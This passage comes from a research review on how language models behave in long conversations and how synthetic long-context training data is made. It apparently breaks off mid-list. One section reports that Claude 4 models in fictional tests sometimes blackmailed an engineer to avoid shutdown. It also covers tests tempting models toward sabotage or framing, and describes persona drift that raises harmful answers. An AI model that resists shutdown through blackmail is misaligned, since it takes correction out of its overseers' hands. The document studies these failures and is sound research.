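Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When they got the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction lost little information.

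Results also became much less consistent. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th-percentile score. The 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. Minimizing the randomness of the models' output made results much more consistent when instructions were complete, but a gap of about 30 points remained when they came in pieces. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

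The number of tokens can't be the main cause, because only the summarising task involved long texts. In a separate test, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became unreliable with just two pieces, and more pieces made little difference. Several messages alone aren't enough to cause the problem. When each message added two sentences to a translation task, the models did about as well as when they got the whole document at once. Unlike the snowball problem, this task never required them to revise the whole answer.

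The researchers also tried repeating what the user had already said, using four of the six tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| As a list of pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

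Even with every piece in the final message, the earlier conversation lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points compared with giving it the same list alone. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer before they have enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on those early answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had similar losses. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

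Too little training on conversations like these could explain the losses, but the study tested finished models and didn't examine their training data. If that is the cause, the missing examples are mostly short, so developers could add them without the expense of training on long sequences. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Drift away from the assistant character

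Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and later training teaches it to act as one character, a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) moved away from that character during conversations.

The researchers first had each model play 275 roles, such as a lawyer or a ghost, while answering a set of questions. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Let $a$ be the average activations when the model answers as its usual self, and $r$ the average when it fully plays other roles. The assistant axis is the direction

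$$v = a - r$$

The further a response's activations lie along this direction, the more assistant-like the response.

Next, another language model played the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks about emotional problems, and philosophical discussions about AI. There were 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The researchers repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

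The models drifted slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. All four kinds had the same maximum number of turns, so length alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers then tried to predict a response's position on the axis from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message's meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. Technical questions and requests for practical tasks kept it close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away.

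The latest message depends partly on the conversation before it, so this analysis can't rule out an effect of the earlier messages. A better test would send the same message at the start of one conversation and at the end of another. Fifteen turns may also be too few to show what happens in the very long conversations that concern OpenAI.

Drift matters for safety because models gave harmful answers more often when they were further from the assistant end of the axis, although some of the other characters were harmless. Lu and colleagues tested a way to limit the drift without more training. If $v$ has length one and $h$ is the model's activations, they replace $h$ with

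$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along the axis. If it is below $\tau$, the formula raises it to $\tau$ without changing the rest of $h$. Otherwise, $h$ stays the same.

In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's character, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers tested it on drifting conversations only in case studies. If it works generally, developers could keep a model in character without collecting long conversations to train on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's method of training recurrent models from varied starting states also avoided the need for long training examples.

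### Is the model just following the conversation?

Users sometimes want a model's conduct to change. A writer may ask for a rougher, more ironic voice, for example, and Lu and colleagues found that such requests move models away from the assistant persona. Pretraining also teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going. On this view, a model that changes its manner late in a conversation is correctly following the direction the conversation has taken.

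This explains the difference between coding and therapy-like conversations in Lu and colleagues' study better than length does. It fits Laban and colleagues' results less well, because the models got the user's final request wrong even though it was clear.

It also doesn't excuse a failure of safeguards. A model may have good reason not to repeat a hotline number in every reply, but a change of tone doesn't make a dangerous answer acceptable. Developers want some rules to hold however the conversation develops. If training conversations always end before the tone changes, a model can't learn from them the difference between "always do this" and "do this until the tone changes". So a model that follows the conversation too closely may also have a gap in its training.

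To separate the effects of length and content, researchers could send the same sensitive message in three settings: on its own, after a long routine conversation, and after an equally long emotional one. If the model handled it badly only after the emotional conversation, length alone would not explain the failure. Lu and colleagues' coding conversations resemble the routine setting, and the results suggest that content matters more than length over 15 turns. But Lu and colleagues measured the model's character, not whether its safeguards still worked at the end.

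### Hurrying near the context limit

Agents can also behave differently as their context fills up. Zhang cites a report by Anthropic's engineers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would "wrap up tasks prematurely" as it approached its context limit. Zhang calls this "context anxiety" and writes that the developers of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model that worked on a single project for eight hours, identified it as a core technical challenge.

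Zhang links this behaviour to a more general decline in reasoning as inputs grow, but the two may have different causes. A session of 180,000 tokens nearly fills a 200,000-token window but takes up less than a fifth of a million-token window. Telling the model that it has more room, while keeping the history the same, should change its behaviour if it hurries because the limit is close, but not if length itself is the cause.

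It is sensible for a model to hurry somewhat, since it may leave the job unfinished if it runs out of room. Reinforcement learning could make it hurry too much if attempts that reach the limit earn no reward, because finishing too early would then be safer than finishing too late. DeepSeek had to correct a similar bias towards short attempts. In such cases, more long training sessions would not help unless developers also changed what they reward in those sessions.

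### How far does training for conduct carry?

Developers can't write a training example for every long conversation, so they need good conduct to carry over to situations that training didn't include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where that didn't happen. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models were acting as agents with tools, but nearly all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools.

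Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation well, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes stories about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This suggests some of the safety training had become tied to the Claude character.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

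| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

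The advice examples were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data from scenarios like those in the tests, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of conduct. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose to 19%.

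In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of this training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from the same examples of good conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents used in the earlier training. Behavior learned from short examples might therefore carry over to long conversations better in one model than in another.

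However, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update sets out research priorities at Anthropic and doesn't report a test of long conversations. Kutasov and colleagues' main experiments didn't vary context length either, so their success with unfamiliar dilemmas doesn't show that a model will keep behaving well throughout a long conversation.

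In one experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat examples and made the instructions more varied. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct in the agent tests improved faster. This suggests that developers could try placing ordinary safety examples after long, unrelated histories, which would take less work than writing a new example for each kind of conversation. This would teach the model that the same rules apply late in a session, but it might not prepare the model for conversations in which the risk builds up gradually, because the right response there depends on the earlier messages.

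## Can synthetic documents teach a model to use long contexts?

Developers can make long training documents by joining short ones or by adding new material to documents that are already long. They can also collect naturally long documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers collected scientific PDFs, including about 12,000 with more than a million tokens each. But natural long documents seldom reward a model for finding and combining distant information, and documents that do are harder to get than documents that are merely long.

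The Olmo 3 developers tried to select the natural documents with the most long-range dependencies by looking for tokens that another model predicted much better with 128,000 tokens of context than with 4,000. One filter dropped the 20% of documents with the fewest such tokens, and another dropped the 20% in which those tokens were bunched most closely together. Neither beat a much cruder filter, which removed text that a file-compression program shrank unusually well or badly.

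Synthetic documents can contain more long-range dependencies than natural ones, but some methods of making them create far more than others.

### Joining related documents

Joining short documents at random creates almost no long-range dependencies, as with the ten unrelated novels described earlier. *Quest* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead joins documents that might answer similar search queries. A small model writes queries for each document, and a program extracts keywords from those queries and assigns one to the document. Documents with the same keyword go into one training sequence. For the keyword "sourdough starter", the sequence might contain a recipe, an article on wild yeast, the history of a bakery and more such pages until it reaches 128,000 tokens.

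Quest is designed to join documents that are related but not too similar. If they are nearly identical, the model can predict each one by copying the one before it. On questions about whole books, with 128,000 tokens of context, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 18.9 after training on Quest's sequences, 17.8 after training on randomly joined documents, and 16.4 after training on documents joined with their closest matches. On a broader set of tasks at 32,000 tokens, Quest's lead over random joining was only 0.4 points.

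The gain carries over to these tests, which look nothing like a collection of web pages, but it is small. Short-context performance stayed the same. In a smaller model, Quest also did slightly better than the same amount of natural long text (22.1 against 21.1). Gao, Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the natural documents coming from only a few fields.

Two documents can share a topic without either helping to predict the other. In *RE3SYN*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore retrieve similar documents, then use a small model's perplexity to try to identify which depend on which and order them accordingly.

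The masks that many developers now put between documents would stop a model from learning any of these dependencies. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that without masks, long training sequences of ordinary, mostly unrelated documents made their 654-million-parameter model worse at nearly everything they tested. A developer who joins related documents would have to remove the masks within each group and keep them between groups.

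### Stitching together rewrites of one source

A developer can also have a language model write the related material. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million tokens of web text and used Llama 3.1 8B to generate up to 32 additions to each document. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with synthetic text in one of three forms:

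- Shuffled rewrites are encyclopedia-style versions of the documents, in random order.
- A stitched megadoc contains all the rewrites of one document, followed by the original.
- A stretched megadoc contains the original cut into equal pieces, with a passage of reasoning before each new piece that works out what comes next from the text so far.

With 32 rewrites, a stitched megadoc is about 24,000 tokens long, while the average original has 1,243. Putting the original last worked better than putting it first. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because rewrites leave out details, so predicting the original from its rewrites is harder than the reverse and teaches the model more.

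A model trained only on web text would need an estimated 1.48 times as much of it to match the loss of the model trained on shuffled rewrites, 1.64 times as much to match the one trained on stitched megadocs, and 1.80 times as much to match the one trained on stretched megadocs. The researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, so the benefit isn't limited to text that resembles the synthetic data. Loss on long computer science papers improved even more. Short-context performance also improved, on documents of fewer than 600 tokens and on three sets of short questions.

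However, the model's context window was only 4,096 tokens, too short to fit a whole large megadoc. Even with a longer window, the model might not learn to use distant text, because the previous rewrite of the same document starts only about 700 tokens earlier and contains much of the same information.

Some of the gain also came from longer training, because megadocs let the researchers take five times as many training steps before the model overfitted. With the settings that suited shuffled rewrites, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites. The study is therefore better evidence that megadocs help a model learn from scarce text than that they teach it to use very long contexts.

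### Adding questions to long documents

A question at the end of a long document can require a model to look back tens of thousands of tokens. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a way to generate such questions, based on the published recipes for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5:

1. Take an academic document of more than 32,000 tokens.
2. Split it into chunks of 1,024 tokens and choose 10% of them at random.
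3. Have another model, Qwen2.5-72B, write a question and answer about each chosen chunk.
4. Add all the questions and answers to the end of the document.

A 100,000-token document has about 98 chunks, so it gets about ten questions. A training sequence might be a whole biology textbook followed by a question about the temperature of some samples, with an answer that appears only in chapter 2.

The model that writes the questions reads one chunk at a time, so it doesn't need to be good at long contexts. But each answer then depends on a single chunk, so the questions teach the model being trained to find a passage but not to combine several. That model may also be able to answer some of the questions without reading the passage.

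NVIDIA tested the method on an earlier 8-billion-parameter model, using the RULER benchmark at 128,000 tokens. The run without synthetic questions scored 70.2. The three runs with them scored 73.7, 79.0 and 81.0, and the last two used training sequences of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Synthetic questions and longer sequences both seem to help, but only one run lacked the questions, so the experiment can't show whether the questions help equally at every training length.

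Sequences of 512,000 tokens were best even though the model's target was 128,000. NVIDIA's explanation is that shorter sequences cut more documents in two, because the training program joins documents end to end and then divides the result into equal lengths. If the cuts fall at random, a 100,000-token document has a 76% chance of being cut when sequences are 131,072 tokens long, but only 19% when they are 524,288. A cut between a passage and its question removes the dependency that the question was meant to create.

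RULER mostly tests whether a model can find items in long texts. The synthetic questions train the same skill, so these scores don't show whether the gain extends to other tasks. NVIDIA reports that making these documents 20% of the training mixture did not lower the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues found that their model had trouble learning retrieval and counting from natural long documents alone. Adding synthetic data aimed at those skills, during either context extension or fine-tuning, improved the skills substantially without harming short-context performance. These findings are plausible because ordinary text almost never requires a reader to count anything across 50,000 tokens. But Yang and colleagues published no scores comparing training with and without the synthetic data, and a larger model might learn more from natural text.

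### Tasks that combine several passages

Olmo 3 uses training tasks that require combining information from many places in a long document. A model writing such tasks would normally have to read long documents well, which is the skill the tasks are meant to teach. Olmo 3 avoids this requirement by using word statistics to find the relevant passages.

They took papers of 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and divided each into two to eight sections. A program picked out phrases that were especially characteristic of each section and collected up to eight snippets that contained each phrase. An earlier Olmo model then wrote tasks from this material, and the developers inserted them at random points in the paper. There were two kinds:

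- Counting tasks ask exactly how many times certain common words appear in a section.
- Rewriting tasks turn the snippets about a phrase into one of 12 formats, such as a school quiz, a debate or a conversation at a dinner party.

A training sequence might therefore begin with part of a physics paper, followed by a question about how often "lattice" appears in it, and then more of the paper. Later it might contain a dialogue between a professor and a student that draws on eight paragraphs. Each task uses material from a section of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the pieces to combine are never more than 32,000 tokens apart.

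The recipe for the 7-billion-parameter model used 50 billion tokens. About 66% came from the short-context data of the previous training stage, 18% from natural long documents and 16% from documents with inserted tasks. The model scored higher on RULER when trained with the inserted tasks than with natural documents alone. But one RULER task is to find the most common words in a long text, which is very close to the inserted counting tasks.

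The developers kept a second benchmark, HELMET, for the end. It includes tasks such as summarising and learning from examples, although it overlaps somewhat with RULER. The scores below are for 65,536-token inputs:

| Model | RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 79.7 | 43.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.7 | 41.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 88.8 | 43.3 |

Olmo 3 compares better with the other models on HELMET than on RULER, so there's no sign that its developers tuned it too closely to RULER. But they don't report a HELMET score for a version trained without the inserted tasks.

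OOLONG tests a different kind of counting, in which a model has to judge what each item is before counting it. Bertsch and colleagues found that the score of the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 32B fell from 59.0 at 8,000 tokens to 34.5 at 64,000. GPT-5's score fell by about as much over the same range, from 85.6 to 61.2. Practice at counting words clearly didn't solve the problem, but Olmo might have lost more without it.

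Olmo 3's context extension also had a noticeable cost on short inputs. In early experiments with 10 billion tokens, a mixture with 66% long documents lowered a set of short-context scores by 2.5 points, while one with 34% lowered them by 0.8. The developers chose the second, but some scores fell much further in the final models:

| Model | Mathematics, before and after | Code, before and after | General questions, before and after |
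|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 59.8 → 54.4 | 31.9 → 30.6 | 71.3 → 72.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 69.7 → 61.4 | 39.7 → 39.7 | 79.4 → 79.7 |

These changes come from the whole stage of context extension, so the inserted tasks may not have caused them. The natural long documents or the change in position encoding could have done as much harm.

### Choosing passages that reduce uncertainty

All of these methods rely on someone's guess about which earlier text will be useful. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EntropyLong*, measure it instead. They use entropy, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. If $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$, the entropy in bits is

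$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

If a model assigns four tokens a probability of 25% each, its prediction has an entropy of 2 bits. If an earlier passage raises one token's probability to 90% and lowers the others to 3.3% each, the entropy falls by 69%, to 0.63 bits.

The method finds positions in a document where entropy is more than two standard deviations above the document's average. It uses the 16 words on either side as a search query and retrieves 32 candidate passages from a collection of more than a billion documents. It then places each candidate in front of the document, recomputes the entropy and keeps the passages that reduce it by more than 40%.

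Suppose an article about a dam names its chief engineer, and the model can't predict the name. A biography that mentions the engineer's work on the dam would make the name much easier to predict. The training sequence would contain this biography and many other useful passages in random order, about 128,000 tokens in all, with the article at the end.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 4 billion tokens of such sequences. They compared it with models trained on Quest's sequences and on those of NExtLong, which mixes relevant documents with similar-looking distractors:

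| Training data | RULER, average from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | RULER at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Quest | 80.5 | 60.1 |
| NExtLong | 85.2 | 78.0 |
| EntropyLong without the entropy check | 85.8 | 79.5 |
| EntropyLong | 87.4 | 81.3 |

Checking that each passage reduces entropy added only 1.6 points to the average. Most of the advantage over Quest came from searching for passages that match specific uncertain points instead of the document's general topic. The check measures how certain the model becomes, not whether it is right, so a biography of the wrong engineer could pass if it made the model confident of the wrong name.

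The strictness of the check mattered about as much as having one. Requiring a reduction of only 20% lowered the average score to 85.5, slightly below the score with no check. Requiring 80% gave 86.5 and left far fewer passages to learn from.

On LongBench-v2, a test with questions about real documents, EntropyLong scored 27.6 after instruction tuning, compared with 24.1 for NExtLong and 22.3 for Quest. The test is unlike the training data, but each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25. The biggest gain was on the longest documents, where EntropyLong scored 31.5 and NExtLong 23.1. That category has only 108 questions, so the difference is nine answers. Average performance on short texts was essentially the same as before training.

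### Updating the data as the model learns

EntropyLong chooses all its passages with the original model, before training starts. *PolicyLong* describes a method that chooses new ones as the model improves:

1. Take a fresh set of documents and use the current model to compute the entropy at every position.
2. Select the positions where the entropy is above a threshold, which rises with each round.
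3. Use the text around each position to retrieve candidate passages.
4. Place each candidate in front of the document and keep those that reduce the entropy by more than a set proportion.
5. Use each passage that remains as a new search query, to find others that closely resemble it. These are called hard negatives, because they look useful but didn't have to pass the entropy check.
6. Shuffle the useful passages and the hard negatives together, with enough hard negatives to fill the sequence, and put the document at the end.
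7. Train the model on a billion tokens of these sequences, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

In the main experiment, the researchers went through this cycle four times with Qwen2.5-3B.

Data chosen with the original model goes out of date because training reduces the uncertainty that made it useful. Where the original model was most uncertain, median entropy fell from 6.63 to 5.34 during training. Loss also fell on the words that the passages were chosen to help predict, most steeply when the passages were close to those words.

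A model learns less from tokens it already predicts well. If it gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the training signal that raises that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. When $p$ rises from 10% to 95%, the signal falls from 0.9 to 0.05. The improved model may also be able to use passages that didn't help the original one, but a fixed dataset will have left those out.

The following scores are for the longest inputs in each benchmark. For LongBench-v2, these are longer than 128,000 tokens.

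| Training data | RULER | HELMET | LongBench-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen2.5-3B) | 63.2 | 39.0 | 20.6 |
| NExtLong | 61.7 | 41.2 | 26.9 |
| EntropyLong | 63.5 | 40.1 | 28.7 |
| PolicyLong | 66.0 | 42.6 | 31.5 |

PolicyLong did best on all three, including the two that look least like its training data. Its lead over EntropyLong on RULER held when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. But the gains over the original model were modest. On RULER, training on EntropyLong's 4 billion tokens added only 0.3 points, and NExtLong lowered the score. PolicyLong barely changed average short-text performance, which went from 58.99 to 59.04.

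About two thirds of PolicyLong's improvement over EntropyLong was possible without updating the model. Averaged over 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, EntropyLong scored 66.7 on RULER and PolicyLong scored 68.5. A version with hard negatives and a rising threshold, but in which the original model chose all the data, scored 67.9.

The choice of hard negatives mattered more. Replacing them with random passages lowered the average over all lengths from 76.7 to 73.8, below EntropyLong's 74.9. A model can easily ignore a random passage about football when it needs the name of an engineer, but it has to read more carefully to ignore biographies of other engineers. Some of the hard negatives may contain the right information, since nothing in the method rules this out.

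The researchers also compared PolicyLong with Olmo 3's own context-extension data, training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 50 billion tokens. At 128,000 tokens, PolicyLong scored 72.7 on RULER and 54.4 on HELMET, against 65.4 and 48.1 for the Olmo data. This comparison is a little unfair, because the Olmo developers designed their mixture for contexts of 64,000 tokens. At that length, PolicyLong's lead shrank to 1.9 points on RULER and 2.5 on HELMET.

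On the 3-billion-parameter model, PolicyLong's advantage over EntropyLong came mainly from two kinds of RULER task. At 128,000 tokens, PolicyLong scored 5.7 points higher than EntropyLong at picking out one item among similar ones and 4.0 points higher at following chains of variables that refer to each other. It scored only 0.5 points higher at finding the most common words, and 0.5 points lower on question answering. These results match the training sequences, which contain hard negatives that give the model practice at telling similar passages apart but nothing that requires it to count. A developer who wanted both skills could try adding counting tasks like Olmo 3's to PolicyLong's sequences.

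## Do skills learned from synthetic long tasks carry over to real ones?

PolicyLong and similar methods train a model to predict the text of long synthetic documents. Developers can also train a skill directly, either by fine-tuning the model on long inputs paired with a question and a correct answer, or by using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

A program can produce such tasks without limit if it chooses the answer before it writes the input. For example, it can pick a number, place it among other random numbers in a prompt and ask for it. Nobody has to read the input to find the answer, however long the input is. People are a poor source of answers at these lengths. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPELL* that human accuracy on the longest documents in LongBench-V2 is 25.1%, about what guessing would give.

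But a program can't know the best summary of a novel in advance. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GoLongRL* that training sets built around retrieval give models little practice in summarising, ranking, aggregating or structured reasoning. They also warn that when a program joins short documents together, a model may learn to find the answer from paragraph boundaries and formatting instead of understanding the documents.

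### From lists of numbers to documents

Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of transfer in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on just 350 lookup tasks. Each prompt contained 85 short lists of number pairs, and the model had to report which number was paired with, for example, 2931, and which list the pair was in. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do this with about 99% accuracy, so they fine-tuned it on 150 examples of a harder version, in which several entries partly matched the one it had to find.

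The researchers then asked the models questions about 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Before the training, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst when the answer was in the middle. Afterward, its accuracy rose by 10.5% when the answer was in the tenth document. Training on the number lists helped more than about the same amount of training on the document questions themselves. The lists contained no facts about the world, which may have protected the models' existing knowledge. Mistral's score on trivia questions stayed the same after training on the lists, while training on three other long-context datasets lowered it by about two to six points.

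However, Mistral did not improve significantly when the other 19 documents were relevant to the question, as they usually are in real search results. The number lists it was trained on had given it no practice in rejecting near matches.

### Retrieval heads

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, looked for what separates synthetic data that transfers from synthetic data that doesn't. They extended Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by fine-tuning them on real or synthetic versions of three tasks:

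- MDQA is the document task that Xiong and colleagues used, with more distracting passages.
- MuSiQue asks questions that require three facts from different documents.
- SummHay asks which two of ten documents support a given statement.

The synthetic versions differed in how natural the key facts and the surrounding text were. The most artificial contained only lists of codes. Llama-3 8B got these F1 scores on the real tasks:

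| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Lists of codes | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best synthetic version | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real examples | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

The best synthetic data worked nearly as well as real data on two tasks but barely helped on MDQA. More realistic data wasn't always better. On MDQA, models trained on synthetic data with real names and natural surrounding text scored 0.31, worse than with no training, while the best synthetic version replaced the names with four-character codes. Real data could also do worse than synthetic data if it lacked variety. Models trained on MuSiQue questions that covered only a limited range of relations scored 0.32, lower than those trained on the best synthetic data.

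These results are less favourable to synthetic data than those of Xiong and colleagues, who used inputs of about 4,000 tokens and fewer training examples.

To explain the differences, Zhao and colleagues examined retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from far back in the input into the answer. Each time the model writes a token, they check where each head is paying the most attention. If that place is the same token within the correct answer's position in the input, the head has retrieved the token. With $G_h$ as the set of tokens that head $h$ retrieves and $y^*$ as the tokens of the correct answer, the head's score on one example is

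$$S_h = \frac{|G_h \cap y^*|}{|y^*|}$$

If a head retrieves three of the answer's four tokens, its score is 0.75. The researchers average each head's score over many examples and count any head whose average is above zero as a retrieval head.

On MuSiQue, the Llama model trained on real data had 129 retrieval heads. A model trained on realistic synthetic data had 112, and one trained on lists of codes had 74. Most of the retrieval heads in those two models were also among the 129.

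To compare two models, the researchers list the scores of all their heads in the same order, as $a$ and $b$, and calculate the cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\sum_h a_h b_h}{\sqrt{\sum_h a_h^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h b_h^2}}$$

The similarity between two models' heads is 1 if the heads' scores are in the same proportions and 0 if no head has a nonzero score in both models. The more closely a synthetic model's heads resembled those of the model trained on real data, the better it tended to do on the real task. Real tasks also differed in the heads they used. For Llama, the similarity was 0.84 between MDQA and MuSiQue but only 0.44 between MDQA and SummHay, so practice at one kind of retrieval may not train the heads used for another.

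Training on synthetic data produced useful attention heads, but the model didn't learn to use them well on natural text. The researchers took the heads that the synthetic-data and real-data models had in common and replaced their outputs in the synthetic-data model with those from the real-data model. For the MDQA model trained on lists of codes, this raised the score from 0.48 to 0.73, while replacing the outputs of the same number of random heads raised it only to 0.50.

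The results were less consistent elsewhere. Replacing the shared heads worked better than replacing either random heads or heads found only in the real model in 11 of 17 comparisons, and it sometimes made good synthetic models worse. The method also needs a model trained on real examples for comparison, so it can't predict transfer to a task without real examples.

### Documents with altered facts

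Real documents are less artificial than number lists, but a model may have read them in pretraining and answer from memory. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Learning to Learn from Context* by changing the facts in the documents. In one check, a model answered every question about a well-known technical standard correctly without seeing it. After they rewrote the standard, the model scored nearly zero without the document, because what it remembered was now wrong.

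They make each training example as follows:

1. Collect a public document, such as a court opinion, a scientific paper or a game's rulebook.
2. Have a language model rename people and things, change numbers, renumber sections and shuffle lists.
3. Have a model write up to three questions about the new version, each with at least seven criteria for a good answer. At least five criteria must cite specific values from the document.
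4. Have a stronger model, the teacher, answer each question once with the document and once without it.
5. Keep the example only if the answer with the document meets at least 60% of the criteria, the answer without it meets at most 30%, and the difference is at least 40 percentage points.

An example passes if, for instance, the model's answer meets eight of ten criteria with the document and two without it. If the counts are six and three, the example fails because the document made too little difference. About a third of the examples failed at first, and the researchers retried each of those once with a new question. With 3,000 examples and a weaker teacher, a model trained on checked examples scored 19.2 on CL-bench, the context-learning benchmark, compared with 17.8 for one trained on unchecked examples.

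Changing the facts also changed how the teacher reasoned. The median length of its reasoning was 4,000 tokens for rewritten documents and 2,600 for originals. In one example, it recited the author and date of an original standard from memory and drafted its answer before checking the first page. For a rewritten standard, it worked through the document and cited its sections 39 times.

The pipeline produced 9,625 examples from 3,515 documents. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the teacher's reasoning and answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for meeting the criteria. The model's CL-bench score rose from 13.7 to 22.8 after fine-tuning, then to 24.6 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score only to 16.9.

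CL-bench isn't an independent test, because the researchers chose documents to match 16 of its 18 categories. These benchmarks are further from the training data:

| Benchmark | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 58.1 | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 62.6 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| MRCR with eight similar items | 65.1 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
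| GraphWalks BFS | 85.7 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 57.7 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (short abstract puzzles) | 47.4 | 63.8 | 51.8 |
| OJBench (competitive programming) | 41.4 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 20.9 | 18.7 | 20.4 |

The largest gain is on puzzles that involve no long documents, so the model clearly learned skills other than reading from its teacher. After fine-tuning, it also reasoned more than twice as long on CL-bench. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the gains, because a different teacher, GLM-5.2, raised the student's CL-bench score to 19.8 without much change in the length of its reasoning. But with GLM-5.2 as the teacher, AA-LCR rose by only 1.3 points and MRCR fell by 2.6, so transfer to other long-context tests depended heavily on which teacher model generated the answers.

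The gains on CL-bench were largest where information memorized in training is least useful. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 17.5% to 31.1% on fictional or unclear material, but only from 9.0% to 12.2% on public documents. This suggests the model learned a general way of working from a document. The method could also teach a model to favor a document over correct information it learned in training, which none of these benchmarks tests.

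### Rewarding the final answer

Fine-tuning shows a model how a teacher answered, while reinforcement learning lets it try for itself. In the method most of these studies use, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each question several times. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that question. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right and earn 1 each, and the others earn 0, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

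Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, therefore had a model try each question four times and kept only those it got right sometimes but not always. This left about 14,000 examples of up to 64,000 tokens. Most came from synthetic tasks, which gave practice in three things:

- Retrieval tasks hide a sentence such as "Alice loves the texture of salmon" and ask who enjoys eating fish.
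- Synthesis tasks require facts from several documents, for example to work out which of several basketball players was youngest when he first won a championship.
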